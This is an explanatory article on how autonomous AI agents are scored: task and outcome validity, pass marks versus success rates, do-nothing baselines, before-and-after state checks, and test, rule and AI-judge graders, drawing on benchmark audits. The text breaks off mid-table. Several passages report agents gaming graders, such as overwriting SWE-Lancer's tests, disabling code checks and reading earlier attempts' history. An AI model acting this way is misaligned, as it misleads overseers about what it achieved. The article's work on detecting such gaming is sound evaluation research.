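# Scoring what an autonomous AI agent achieved: outcome measures, pass marks and their errors

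## From an agent's actions to a score

An AI agent is a system, built around an AI model, that works towards a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. It has tools, such as a web browser, a command line or access to a database, and it repeatedly acts, receives the result and picks its next action. Scoring an agent means deciding, once it has stopped, whether its actions had the effect somebody wanted and whether the result is good enough. Companies and governments need such scores to decide which agents to adopt. Many developers of the most capable models have also committed to using measured capabilities to determine which safeguards they need, as Kwa, West and colleagues noted in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

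The field does not yet have a standard vocabulary. In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released draft guidance on evaluating models and agents. In the accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it asked the public which common terms still needed a standard meaning.

A task is a job with a starting point, a goal and a way to tell whether an agent reached the goal. The environment is everything the agent can act on, such as files, web pages or a customer database. Evaluators often put it inside a sandbox, an isolated machine meant to keep the agent from affecting other systems. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, together with the record of its steps (the transcript) and the state it leaves behind. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls the attempt a "trial" in its guide *Demystifying evals for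 AI agents*. So does NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, in its best-practice document *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

A grader turns a run into a score. It can be a program, another AI model or a person. Researchers also call it a verifier, evaluator, oracle or judge. The score is a number, often 0 or 1. The pass mark is the lowest score that counts as a success, and the success rate is the share of runs that reach it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with their graders.

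An agent's score always depends on both the model and the scaffold, the software that carries out the model's tool calls and feeds the results back to it. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* that the same model can look competent under one scaffold and helpless under another.

### The chain from action to claim

Anthropic's guide describes a flight-booking agent that finishes by telling the customer that the booking is complete. The outcome is whether the database holds a reservation, not what the agent says. Suppose the customer wanted the cheapest direct flight on Friday. Getting from that wish to a general statement about the agent takes eight stages, and something can go wrong at each one.

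1. Intended effect: the customer should hold one seat on the right flight, with nothing else changed. The written task can leave out part of this, such as the word "direct".
2. Actions: the agent searches, compares prices and calls the booking tool. A dead website or an expired password can stop a perfectly able agent here.
3. Resulting state: the database now holds a new reservation. The agent may also have altered something nobody asked it to touch, such as an older booking.
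4. Evidence: some of that state reaches the grader, say the newest row in the table of reservations. Damage outside that row cannot lower the score.
5. Score: the grader compares the evidence with what the task's author expects and returns a number. It can reject a right answer for its format or accept a wrong one that happens to match.
6. Pass or fail: the evaluator compares the score with the pass mark. A badly placed mark lets poor work through or turns good work away.
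7. Success rate: the evaluator repeats all this over many runs and reports the share that passed. A handful of runs gives a noisy share, and runs that suffer from the same fault, such as too little memory, are not independent evidence.
8. Claim: somebody concludes that the agent can book travel. The tasks may be tidier than the work that the claim covers.

Breaks of this sort are common enough to matter. Dong and colleagues re-examined 150 runs in which agents operated websites and desktop software, all recorded as failures by five benchmarks. Two AI models relabelled every run, and two groups of people independently labelled 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. By the final labels, 23 of the 150 failure verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 of these cases the agent had done the task and the grader rejected the result. In the other seven the task was impossible as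 it stood; one asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. Verdicts also depended on the evidence stage, since removing the screenshots from the transcripts changed 12 verdicts by one of the AI judges and 13 by the other. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it does not estimate how many recorded successes were wrong.

Scoring errors can be large. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research results. One of its researchers then found several faults, including a grader that marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After repairs the score was 95%, but Anthropic switched to a less restrictive scaffold at the same time, so the repairs don't account for the whole increase. The evaluation organisation METR found tasks in its own suite where the pass mark was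 higher than the score agents were told to reach, which penalised models that followed the instructions.

Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with a changing environment, than on clean tasks that take people the same amount of time. An agent's success rate on clean tasks therefore tends to overstate its ability.

### Two kinds of validity and two kinds of error

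*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides the faults in such tests into failures of task validity and failures of outcome validity. Task validity holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity holds when the grader's verdict correctly indicates whether the agent did the task. A success rate measures an ability only if both hold, because we infer from the verdict whether the agent did the task, and from that whether it has the ability.

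Outcome validity can fail in two directions.

| | Agent achieved the intended effect | Agent did not achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes the run | True pass | False pass |
| Grader fails the run | False fail | True fail |

False fails make an agent look weaker than it is, and false passes make it look stronger. Both also affect training when developers train a model on graded runs. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a study of AI judges, notes that rejecting successful runs throws away good training examples, while accepting failed runs adds bad ones. One kind of error can do more harm than the other, even when both are equally common. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) argues that if a judge cannot inspect the environment, its safety depends on its tendency to credit failures, so overall agreement with the truth is the wrong test. That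 seems right for most decisions about deployment, because a false fail usually leads to a second look, whereas a false pass may go unnoticed until the agent is working for real customers.

The table has no cell for a failure of task validity, which can be counted among the true passes. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench contains airline tasks that are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules do not allow anyone to change. The correct final state for these tasks is an unchanged database, so, as Zhu and colleagues pointed out, an agent that only returns empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% achieved by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The grader was right about the database, but these passes don't show whether the agent knows the ticket rules. A run's cell depends on how the task's author defined the intended effect, so the same runs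 would be false passes if the definition also required the customer to learn that the change is impossible.

### Why agents are harder to grade than question-answering models

A program scores a multiple-choice test by comparing the letter the model returns with an answer key. Nothing else in the world has changed, and there is little room to dispute the score unless the key contains errors.

An agent can reach the correct result in many ways, so *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on benchmarks for agents that converse and use tools, holds that correctness must depend on the state an agent brings about, regardless of the sequence of actions that led there. Anthropic reached much the same view in practice. It found that checking for particular tool calls in a particular order was too rigid, because agents regularly found valid approaches that the designers had not foreseen. Grading the final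 state does not entirely solve this problem. In one flight-booking task, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and so failed the evaluation as written, though Anthropic considers its solution better for the user. The airline might disagree, so the task's author has to decide in advance whose interests the intended effect covers, because a grader cannot settle that afterwards.

The environment can also change after a task is written. OSWorld, a benchmark for operating a desktop computer, includes tasks on live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section, making one agent's measured success rate there 28 percentage points too low. Leftover data from earlier runs can instead make scores too high. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history from previous attempts.

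An agent can complete its task but cause bad side effects, such as deleting somebody's files. A grader that checks only the requested change will miss this, so Zhu and colleagues advise also checking states that should have stayed the same. Using an AI judge doesn't easily solve this problem. In the tests for *AgentHorizon*, the main judges identified bad side effects less reliably than any other type of failure.

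Finally, the agent may be able to tamper with the grader. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on a file system that the agent could write to. The password prevented the agent from reading the tests but not from overwriting them. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could replace them with a test that always succeeds and score 100% without doing any of the work. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's own transcripts for cheating and found agents that had disabled checks in the code to pass. Gaming the score means raising it without achieving the intended effect, and an agent with a command line has far more ways to do this than a student taking a written exam.

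### A worked example

The calculations from here on use an invented example. An agent must make a program faster without changing its output. The program initially takes 120 seconds to run. The reference solution, a known good answer written by the task's author, takes 30 seconds. Five skilled people have attempted the task, and the agent has had eight runs.

| Version of the program | Running time in seconds |
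|---|---|
| Starting program | 120 |
| Reference solution | 30 |
| Five skilled people | 50, 42, 38, 33, 28 |
| Eight agent runs | 60, 45, 41, 40, 39, 36, 35, 31 |

The set-up is plausible. In one task that Kwa and colleagues used, the agent must speed up a tool for testing trading strategies 30-fold while preserving all its functions. They gave each agent about eight runs at each task.

Even the slowest agent run halved the original time. The median agent run reached 39.5 seconds, close to the median person's 38. One person beat the reference solution's 30 seconds, so that is not the best possible result, but no agent run matched the reference. A grader would have to check separately whether the output stayed the same, because the times don't show it.

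### The pass mark and the required success rate

Deciding whether an agent is good enough takes two thresholds, which people often confuse. The pass mark applies to a single run and sets how fast the program must become. The required success rate applies to many runs or tasks and sets how often the agent must reach the pass mark before somebody acts on the result, for instance by deploying the agent or adding safeguards.

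Assuming that all eight runs preserved the output, a run passes if its time is at or below the pass mark. With a pass mark of 40 seconds, five of the eight runs pass. That success rate of 62.5% meets a required rate of 50% but not one of 80%. With the same eight programs and a pass mark of 38 seconds, the median person's time, only three runs pass. The success rate drops to 37.5%, and the agent misses both requirements. At 60 seconds, all eight runs pass and the agent meets both.

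"A 50% threshold" is therefore ambiguous. As a pass mark, it could mean achieving half of the reference solution's saving, which is a time of 75 seconds, and every run does better than that. As a required success rate, it means that at least four of the eight runs must pass, whatever the pass mark is. A stricter pass mark can't make up for a low success rate, and a high success rate can't make up for a pass mark that is too lenient. Somebody who needs 40 seconds can't use an agent that always reaches 60, and somebody who needs the job done every night can't use one that reaches 31 seconds in only one run out of eight.

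Kwa and colleagues use both thresholds in one method. They first score every run as a success or a failure, using a pass mark for each task that represents human performance. They then estimate an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the agent is expected to succeed at a chosen rate. Raising that rate from 50% to 80% made the horizons four to six times shorter, even though the pass marks and the result of every run stayed the same.

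## Stating the intended effect and what would have happened without the agent

A pass mark or required success rate means little until someone has written down what the agent should bring about. Evaluators should do this before the first run, because once they have read the transcripts they will be tempted to count whatever the agent happened to do well. With the intended effect written down, they can check whether it occurred. To tell whether the agent caused it, they also need to know what would have happened without the agent.

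### Writing the success condition

A success condition has four parts: the states that must be true at the end, the states that must not have changed, when to check, and the constraints on how the agent reaches the end states. For the invented task of making a program faster, it could look like this.

| Part of the condition | Program that must run faster |
|---|---|
| True at the end | Running time is at or below the pass mark, and the output matches the original program's on inputs the agent has not seen |
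| Unchanged | Every file outside the program's own folder, including the tests and the timing script |
| Time of the check | After the agent has stopped, on a freshly started machine |
| Constraints on the route | No stored answers, no changes to the clock, no copying of the reference solution |

A fresh start matters because an agent can otherwise get credit for results that were already there. Zhu and colleagues describe a case in KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write fast routines for graphics processors. The grader ran the reference solution first and left its answers in memory, where the agent's routine could read them.

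Even a careful description of the end state can allow more than one result. One task in BIRD, a benchmark on turning questions into database queries, is to find the name, independence year and surface area of the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, one sensible query returns both and another returns only one. The task's author can accept either result or rewrite the question to have a single answer, but a grader that accepts only one result will reject good work.

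### Comparing the state before and after

A grader that checks only for the requested change will pass an agent that made the change and did damage elsewhere. To catch the damage, the grader can record the state before and after the run and examine every difference. Suppose the flight-booking agent from the previous section leaves these records.

| Record | Before | After | Status of the change |
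|---|---|---|---|
| Friday's flight | No reservation | One seat, direct | Required |
| Older booking for March | Seat 14C | Cancelled | Neither required nor allowed |
| Time of last login | Monday | Tuesday | Allowed |

A check of the goal alone passes this run, whereas a comparison of the two states fails it. More exactly, let D be the set of differences between the two states, R the changes the task requires, and A the changes it allows without requiring them. The run passes if

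R ⊆ D ⊆ R ∪ A

which means that every required change happened and nothing else did, apart from what the task allows. The check of the goal alone tests only the left half, R ⊆ D. Where several results are acceptable, the author writes one R for each. A run with a do-nothing agent, which takes no useful action, helps to fill in A: if a log file or a clock changes while the agent does nothing, the agent is not responsible for that change.

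Benchmarks differ in how much of the final state they check. The grader in *τ-Bench*, a customer-service benchmark, compares the final database with an annotated goal state. Zhu and colleagues accept that this covers records irrelevant to the task as well as relevant ones, because the database is the whole environment. They fault OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, and WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, for checking only the parts of the state that the task concerns. *Agent-Diff* (2026) bases its grading on the expected change in state, across 224 tasks in business software such as Slack and Google Calendar.

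Comparing the two snapshots can show only what they contain. An agent that reads somebody's private messages leaves the database as it was, and so does one that deletes a file and restores it an hour later. Checking constraints on how the agent reaches its result therefore requires a log of its actions as well as a record of the state. The evaluator must also decide how much a breach lowers the score. One option is a gate, which sets the whole score to zero.

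### Subtracting the outcome without the agent

The effect of an agent is the outcome with it minus the outcome without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same customer request, because the company either used the agent on it or didn't. A company can instead assign requests at random to two groups, use the agent on only one group, and compare the outcomes. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except whether the agent was used.

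Take an invented company with 400 support tickets. It assigns 200 to a service that includes the agent, which resolves 140 of them (70%). The other 200 go to the service without the agent, which resolves 90 (45%). The effect is 25 percentage points. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 200) ≈ 0.094

or about 9 points either way, so the data are compatible with an effect of anything from roughly 16 to 34 points. If the company announced that its agent resolves 70% of tickets, the figure would be accurate but would give the agent credit for a great deal that staff and customers manage by themselves. The agent added about 50 resolved tickets, not 140. Even the 50 is a net figure, because the agent may have rescued 60 tickets and spoiled ten.

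"Without the agent" also needs a definition, and here it means the company's ordinary service. The same agent would have a much larger effect compared with an unstaffed help desk, and perhaps none compared with a good older chatbot. The groups also have to stay separate. If the same staff serve both, an agent that reduces their workload gives them more time for the comparison group, which raises the 45% and makes the agent's effect look smaller than it is.

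### The do-nothing agent

In a test environment, a do-nothing agent serves as the group without the agent. It takes almost no resources to run, and its score shows how much credit a task gives for doing nothing. In the speed-up example, it leaves the program at 120 seconds. The median agent run reduces that to 39.5 seconds, so we can attribute the whole saving of 80.5 seconds to the agent.

τ-bench gives away much more. Besides the 38% of airline tasks already mentioned, a do-nothing agent passes 6% of the retail tasks, as Zhu and colleagues found. In the notation above, R is empty for these tasks, so an agent that changes nothing meets the condition. When a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, a competent agent looks up the ticket and refuses, whereas the do-nothing agent never looks.

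Subtracting one overall score from the other is too crude here. The GPT-4o agent scored 35% on the airline tasks, 3 points below the do-nothing agent, but it may still have passed tasks that the do-nothing agent failed. Of the 50 airline tasks, 19 reward inaction and 31 require a change or an answer. An agent could score 35% by passing none of those 31, or by passing 56% of them and failing the other 19. Evaluators should report the two kinds of task separately, because the overall score is the same in both cases.

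Repeating the runs doesn't help either. τ-bench measures reliability by whether an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, and the do-nothing agent scores 38% however large k is, because it always behaves the same way. An agent that prints the entire database in reply to every customer does slightly better, with 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks, because some tasks only require a particular piece of text to appear somewhere in the reply.

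The benchmark's developers and users have since patched it. *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios* reports that Sierra audited the simulated customers in both sections and repaired faults such as conversations that ended too early. Princeton's HAL leaderboard lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as having known faults (*Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*) and offers the other 26 as a separate set (*Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*). Some of the discarded answer keys required the agent to cancel flights when the airline's policy forbade it. The maintainers released corrected task sets in March 2026 and now mark the original version as outdated, according to *Τ bench*, an encyclopedia-style page on systems-analysis.ru.

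A corrected answer key can still reward inaction when the correct outcome is an unchanged database, so anyone who uses a new version should test it again with an agent that does nothing. A more direct remedy is to require that the agent look up the ticket and tell the customer why it refused.

Benchmarks should keep some tasks that reward inaction, because knowing when to leave things alone is a real ability. *Coding Agents Are 'Fixing' Correct Code* (Vaughan, 2026) describes FixedBench, an ETH Zurich benchmark of 200 cases built around bug reports for problems that somebody has already fixed. The correct response is to change nothing. Every major coding agent failed more than a third of the time, and some failed nearly two-thirds. However, an agent that never does anything would get full marks. One way to measure the ability fairly is to pair each case with one in which the bug is still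 there, and count only the pairs where the agent gets both right. The do-nothing agent would then score zero, even though it passes half the individual cases.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Reporting a trivial agent's score is one item in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues wrote to help people build and assess benchmarks for agents. They selected 17 agent benchmarks from those that large AI developers had used between January 2024 and March 2025 and some that had won awards at academic conferences. They drew the checklist's items from good practice in these benchmarks, published reports of faults, neighbouring fields such as software testing, and their own experience of building benchmarks. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* has 20 items on outcome validity, 10 on task validity and 13 on reporting. An assessor gives each applicable item one point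 or none.

Three of the outcome items concern comparing states. One is the check of irrelevant states. The other two require that the reference include every state that success could produce, and that the target be complex enough that a trivial change is unlikely to match it. τ-bench's impossible tasks fail the last requirement.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten fell short in reporting. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, the team's plain-language summary, adds that eight of the ten did not disclose known issues. In the item-by-item assessments, the team credits only GAIA with reporting a result for a trivial agent, in this case a search engine.

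The faults varied a great deal in size. KernelBench overstated the share of correct routines by about 31 percentage points because its tests changed the numbers fed to each routine but not the shape of the data or its layout in memory. WebArena's errors shifted scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points. In one case, an AI judge accepted a travel time of "45 + 8 minutes" although the right answer was 63. Auditors can measure such faults more directly by feeding the grader answers they know are wrong.

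The checklist's main trial was on CVE-Bench, where agents attack copies of real web applications with known security holes. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe two large repairs in *CVE-Bench v2.0*. One affected nine tasks where the attacker puts a SLEEP instruction into a database query and infers from the delay whether a guess about the hidden data was right. The old grader searched the database's log for a SLEEP instruction, so an agent could pass by placing one in a part of the query that never ran. The new grader requires data from a specific column. Agents' success rates fell by up to 32.5 percentage points because the old grader had checked for a sign of the attack instead of its effect.

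The other repair was to a grader that didn't check what had caused the result. In three tasks, the agent must make the web application contact a forbidden server. The old grader checked only whether anything had contacted the server, so agents passed by contacting it themselves. The team noticed because an agent built on GPT-4o, not a strong model for this work, kept succeeding at a task that should have been hard. The server now accepts traffic only from the web application, and success rates fell by up to 10 percentage points.

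This is good evidence that the checklist can reveal serious faults, but the people who wrote it were also repairing their own benchmark, so it is less clear how much another team would find with it. The items leave room for judgement, and the published assessments are not entirely consistent. WebArena lost the point for having no exploitable flaws because a do-nothing agent passes some of its tasks, but τ-bench kept that point even though a do-nothing agent passes many more of its tasks. The checklist is therefore more useful for finding particular faults than for ranking benchmarks by their total scores.

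### Activity, output and effect

Outside a test environment, the intended effect often comes several steps after the agent's own work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks some of these steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Developers from the same year would have made a poor comparison group because many who appeared not to use AI may have been using it privately.

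| Measure | Change | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | +180% | Activity |
| Projects worked on | +50% | Activity, more broadly |
| Releases (packaged versions of the software) | +30% | Output |
| Total use of new apps in their first three months | No increase | Nearest to effect |

A developer can make any number of commits without producing anything another person can install. People can install a release, but perhaps nobody does. The effect is whatever changes for the people the software is meant to serve, and even usage only approximates that. Judging the tools by commits instead of releases would make the reported gain six times as large.

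However, the rows don't all cover the same tools. The 180% figure includes agents that work without supervision, but the 30% figure doesn't. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate these agents' effect on releases, because the agents cannot release software directly.

Demirer and colleagues also did not assign the tools at random, so developers who were about to start a busy period may have been more likely to adopt one. To limit this problem, the researchers matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and repeated the analysis on coding tools that don't use AI. These steps make the estimates more credible, but a randomised trial would still be better.

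Their explanation for the shrinking gains is that people remain the bottleneck in the later stages, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If AI multiplies the earlier output by a factor G and human effort stays fixed, the later stage's output grows by a factor of

[θG^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

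Here θ measures how heavily the later stage depends on the earlier one, and σ measures how easily more of the earlier output can replace human effort. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Suppose, for illustration, that θ is 0.5. A 180% increase in the earlier output then raises the later output by 24%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%, so past a certain point extra activity is almost no evidence of extra output.

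The evidence on usage is weaker because it comes from totals over time in four app marketplaces, without a matched comparison group. The number of new apps grew broadly from 2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and hardly at all on SourceForge, but total use of new apps did not grow in any of the four. Eastwood likewise reports no corresponding rise in downloads or reviews. Usage might have fallen without AI, in which case AI had an effect that the totals don't show. The data do rule out the simple story that more code quickly led to more use.

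### Late effects and shared work

Three months may also be too short. The share of new apps that don't attract even a modest audience has risen, and Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional apps are poor or users need longer to discover them. A later check could help separate the two explanations.

The measured effect on support tickets can depend on when they are checked. Suppose that within two weeks customers reopen 20 of the 140 tickets resolved with the agent, but only four of the 90 resolved without it. That leaves 120 and 86 resolved tickets, or 60% and 43%, so the effect drops from 25 percentage points to 17, give or take about 10. An evaluator should fix the date of the check in advance and use the same delay for both groups. With a longer delay, the company may have switched to a different model by the time the result arrives.

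When people and agents work together, subtracting the team's result without the agent from its result with the agent gives the effect of adding the agent, not the agent's share of the credit. If a ticket needs both a diagnosis from the agent and approval from a member of staff, removing either one leaves it unresolved. Subtraction therefore gives each of them credit for the whole ticket, which adds up to two tickets when only one was resolved. To learn more, a company can compare people alone, the agent alone and both together. It should also record the hours people spend, since an agent might raise the share of resolved tickets while taking up twice as much staff time.

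Adding an agent can make results worse. Demirer and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Becker and colleagues (2025) in which coding agents made experienced developers 19% less productive, though other studies found gains of 35–40%. These results concern earlier tools and particular groups of developers, so they cannot replace a comparison in the setting where a company plans to use the agent.

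In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, both the agent and the simulated customer can use tools and change the same environment, according to AISBench's *τ²-Bench*. The final state therefore doesn't show who fixed the problem, so the grader needs a log of who did what. The do-nothing run has to keep the simulated customer active, because a customer who can change settings may sometimes solve the problem without the agent's help.

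## Choosing how the outcome is checked

Once the success condition is written down, someone has to choose a grader to check whether the agent met it. Most graders are one of five kinds, and many tasks need more than one.

| Grader | How it reaches a verdict | Main cost | Usual error | Tasks it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | Compares the agent's answer with a stored one | Writing the answer key | False fail | Questions with one short answer |
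| Software tests | Run the agent's code and compare its behaviour with what the author expects | Writing thorough tests | False pass | Programming |
| Check of the final state | Compares files or records with a target | Building an environment that evaluators can reset and inspect | False fail, when the target leaves out a valid result | Bookings, edits, changes of settings |
| AI judge | Applies written criteria to the agent's work | A fee for every run | Depends on the model and the evidence it receives | Reports, spreadsheets, presentations |
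| Expert review | A skilled person examines the work | Hours of skilled time | Disagreement between reviewers | Work whose quality is hard to put into rules |

### Text matching

Whole-string matching requires the agent's reply to be identical to the stored answer, while substring matching only requires the reply to contain it. Each method takes a fraction of a second and always gives the same result for the same text.

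Whole-string matching mostly produces false fails, because there are many ways to write the same answer. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a data-engineering benchmark, describes a task where the agent had to give the growth rate of each country's GNP. The agent wrote growth of 4.41% as 0.0441, the answer key had 4.41, and the grader marked all 178 countries wrong.

Substring matching tolerates extra words but allows false passes. "Not Ebola" contains "Ebola", and a reply that lists every possible answer contains the right one. *Scientific Agents* (2026) tested its grader for biology questions on invented replies of this sort. The grader rejected 31 deliberately wrong replies and accepted 16 of 17 right ones. It rejected the other right one because it read only the first number.

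Before it can compare anything, the grader has to find the answer. Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, ran a data-analysis agent called LAMBDA on 153 questions with numerical answers. A person who read all the transcripts found that 72 answers were right. The graders then did very differently on the same work:

| How the grader finds the answer | Right answers accepted (of 72) | Success rate it would report |
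|---|---|---|
| Takes the last number in the reply | 19 | 12% |
| Takes numbers from the passage that best matches the question | 62 | 41% |
| Has an AI model read the whole reply | 70 | 46% |

The true success rate was 47%. None of the graders accepted any of the 81 wrong answers, so their only errors were rejections of correct answers. A single annotator, who could see the automated grades, assigned the labels, which may make the graders look slightly more accurate than they were.

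Asking LAMBDA for a plain number also helped. The agent tends to end with suggestions for next steps, which make the answer hard to find or add irrelevant figures. Without a follow-up request for a single number, even the AI model accepted only 25 of the 72, mostly because it couldn't find an answer in the first reply. The easiest fix for a benchmark's author is to state the required format in the task.

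When the answer is a number, the task author must also decide how close it has to be to count as correct. In *ReplicationBench* (2025), agents try to reproduce results from astrophysics papers, and the papers' own authors set the tolerance for each value. They are in a good position to know how far two correct analyses can differ.

### Software tests

A unit test feeds chosen inputs to one part of a program and compares the output with the expected one. A fuzz test generates many inputs automatically and compares the program's outputs with those of a reference solution. An end-to-end test works through a whole task as a user would, for instance by logging in, filling a basket and paying. These tests check only what the code does, so they can accept solutions the test's author did not anticipate.

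The usual error with tests is the false pass, because they cover only some of the situations the program will have to handle. Zhu and colleagues give the example of relu, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If all the test inputs are negative, a program that always returns zero passes. Low coverage, meaning that the tests run only a small share of the code, is a useful warning sign, but high coverage is weaker evidence of good tests because a test can run a line without checking its result.

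SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark in which agents resolve real issues, such as bug reports, from open-source projects. It grades each patch (a proposed change to the code) with the project's own tests. People have checked the 500 issues in its Verified edition by hand, but agents could still pass 5.2% of them with an incorrect patch, according to a study by Yu and colleagues that Zhu and colleagues cite. These errors made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

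Tests can also fail good work, for example by requiring a detail that the task never mentioned. They can also be "flaky", giving different results on the same code. In the speed-up example, a busy machine could make a 39-second program miss a 40-second pass mark, so the grader should time each program several times and use the median.

### Checks of the final state

Comparing the state before and after a run, as described in the previous section, works well when the environment is a single database and the author knows the right final contents. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) tested the grader of τ-bench by replaying a successful run with small alterations. The original scored 1. A version that wrote a wrong value to the database and a version that gave the customer a wrong answer both scored 0, although neither alteration changed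 the form of the run.

On open-ended tasks it is much harder to list every valid result. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 runs from five web-task benchmarks and compared the labels with the results of the benchmarks' official graders, which apply fixed rules to the agent's answer or the final state. The graders passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts judged successful. The experts agreed with 83.8% of the graders' passes.

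### Scores for form alone

A grader can award points in many sensible-sounding categories without ever comparing the agent's work with the truth. ComtradeBench, which Zhang and colleagues built and later audited, had such a grader. The agent has to download trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and rows of totals, and submit the cleaned records with a summary and a log. The grader awarded up to 30 of the 100 points for "correctness" by comparing the number of records the agent submitted with the number the agent reported. It gave points for robustness if the agent mentioned a retry in its log, whether or not the retry had recovered any data.

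The team tested this grader on prepared submissions. Correct records scored 0.987 out of 1, as did entirely invented records with a consistent summary. An empty file with a tidy summary and log scored 0.648. A contradictory summary lowered the score of correct records by 0.398, to below that of the empty file.

The repaired grader compares the submitted records with the true ones, which the evaluators know because a program generates the data. Llama-3.3-70B, which submitted no correct records in one of the later tests, scored 0.523 with the old grader and 0 with the new one. The grader's designers had also predicted that steadily worsening faults would harm agents more than constant ones. The old scores seemed to confirm this for GPT-5, but the effect vanished when they compared the same runs with the true records.

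Repairing ComtradeBench's grader was not enough to tell the models apart. The original scaffold did the retrying, cleaning and submitting for the model, so all seven models in one comparison submitted identical files and tied under both the original and repaired graders. Their scores separated fully only when the models did this work themselves and the grader checked the records.

Checking only the form of an agent's output is legitimate when the claim is only about form. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard checks whether a model's call to a tool matches the tool's specification. Zhang and colleagues tested its grader on 400 correct calls and 1,600 damaged ones, and it classified all of them correctly. A pass shows only that the call fits the specification, because the grader does not run the call to see whether it works.

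### AI judges

An AI judge is a model that examines an agent's work and decides whether it meets written instructions. For complex work, these instructions are usually a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge marks as met or unmet, such as whether a valuation lies within 5% of a stated figure. An AI judge can assess a slide deck or a financial model that a fixed rule could not adequately check, but it can also credit work that only looks right.

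On the web tasks described above, the official graders' fixed rules rejected many successful runs, while AI judges passed many failed ones. A judge that used GPT-4o accepted 83.1% of the successful runs, far more than the official graders did, but only 69.8% of the runs it accepted had succeeded. That was the highest share among the 12 judges Lù and colleagues tested, all of which used models from 2025 or earlier.

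*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests newer judges on harder material. The study used 24 investment-banking tasks, each with one agent's finished spreadsheets, slides and documents, and a rubric of 67 to 128 criteria. Two practising bankers independently marked all 2,464 criteria. They agreed on 92.1%, and a senior reviewer settled the rest and corrected mistakes. The agents met 66.3% of the criteria according to the final labels.

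The researchers then compared four AI judges, including their own, Gandalf, against these labels. They repeated the comparison on 396 criteria from a private set of personal-assistant tasks, such as managing calendars and sending messages. All four judges in the table use the same model, Gemini 3 Flash.

| Judge | Evidence it receives | Wrong verdicts, banking | Wrong verdicts, assistant tasks | Cost of grading the 24 banking runs |
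|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Opens files and runs checks of its own choice in a copy of the agent's workspace | 9.2% | 5.3% | $9.81 |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from the files that changed | 10.3% | 21.8% | $46.73 |
| AutoRubric | The transcript, without the finished files | 11.1% | 7.6% | $80.92 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Reads files in a fixed sequence of steps | 18.5% | 19.8% | $53.25 |

The evidence available to the grader explains much of the pattern. Archipelago does nearly as well as Gandalf when the result is a set of documents, but extracted text doesn't reliably show whether the agent sent a message or created an appointment. Accuracy also depends on the type of criterion. On the banking tasks, Gandalf was wrong on 4.8% of the criteria that ask for a particular figure and about 16% of those that concern visual presentation. Grading can also cost more than the work being graded.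 Producing the 24 runs cost only $14.36.

Because two-thirds of the criteria were met, a judge that always answers "met" would be right 66.3% of the time without finding a single fault. Dücker and colleagues therefore used a measure called F1, which concentrates on the unmet criteria. Let C be the number of unmet criteria the judge catches, A the number of unmet criteria it wrongly accepts, and R the number of met criteria it wrongly rejects. Then

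F1 = 2C / (2C + A + R)

A perfect judge scores 1, and the judge that always answers "met" scores 0. But A and R count equally, so a judge that is too generous can have the same F1 as one that is too harsh. This happened when the researchers changed the model inside Gandalf. The counts below are averages over three gradings of the banking tasks.

| Model inside Gandalf | F1 | Unmet criteria wrongly accepted (of 831) | Met criteria wrongly rejected (of 1,633) | Share of all criteria marked as met |
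|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.864 | 115 | 111 | 66% |
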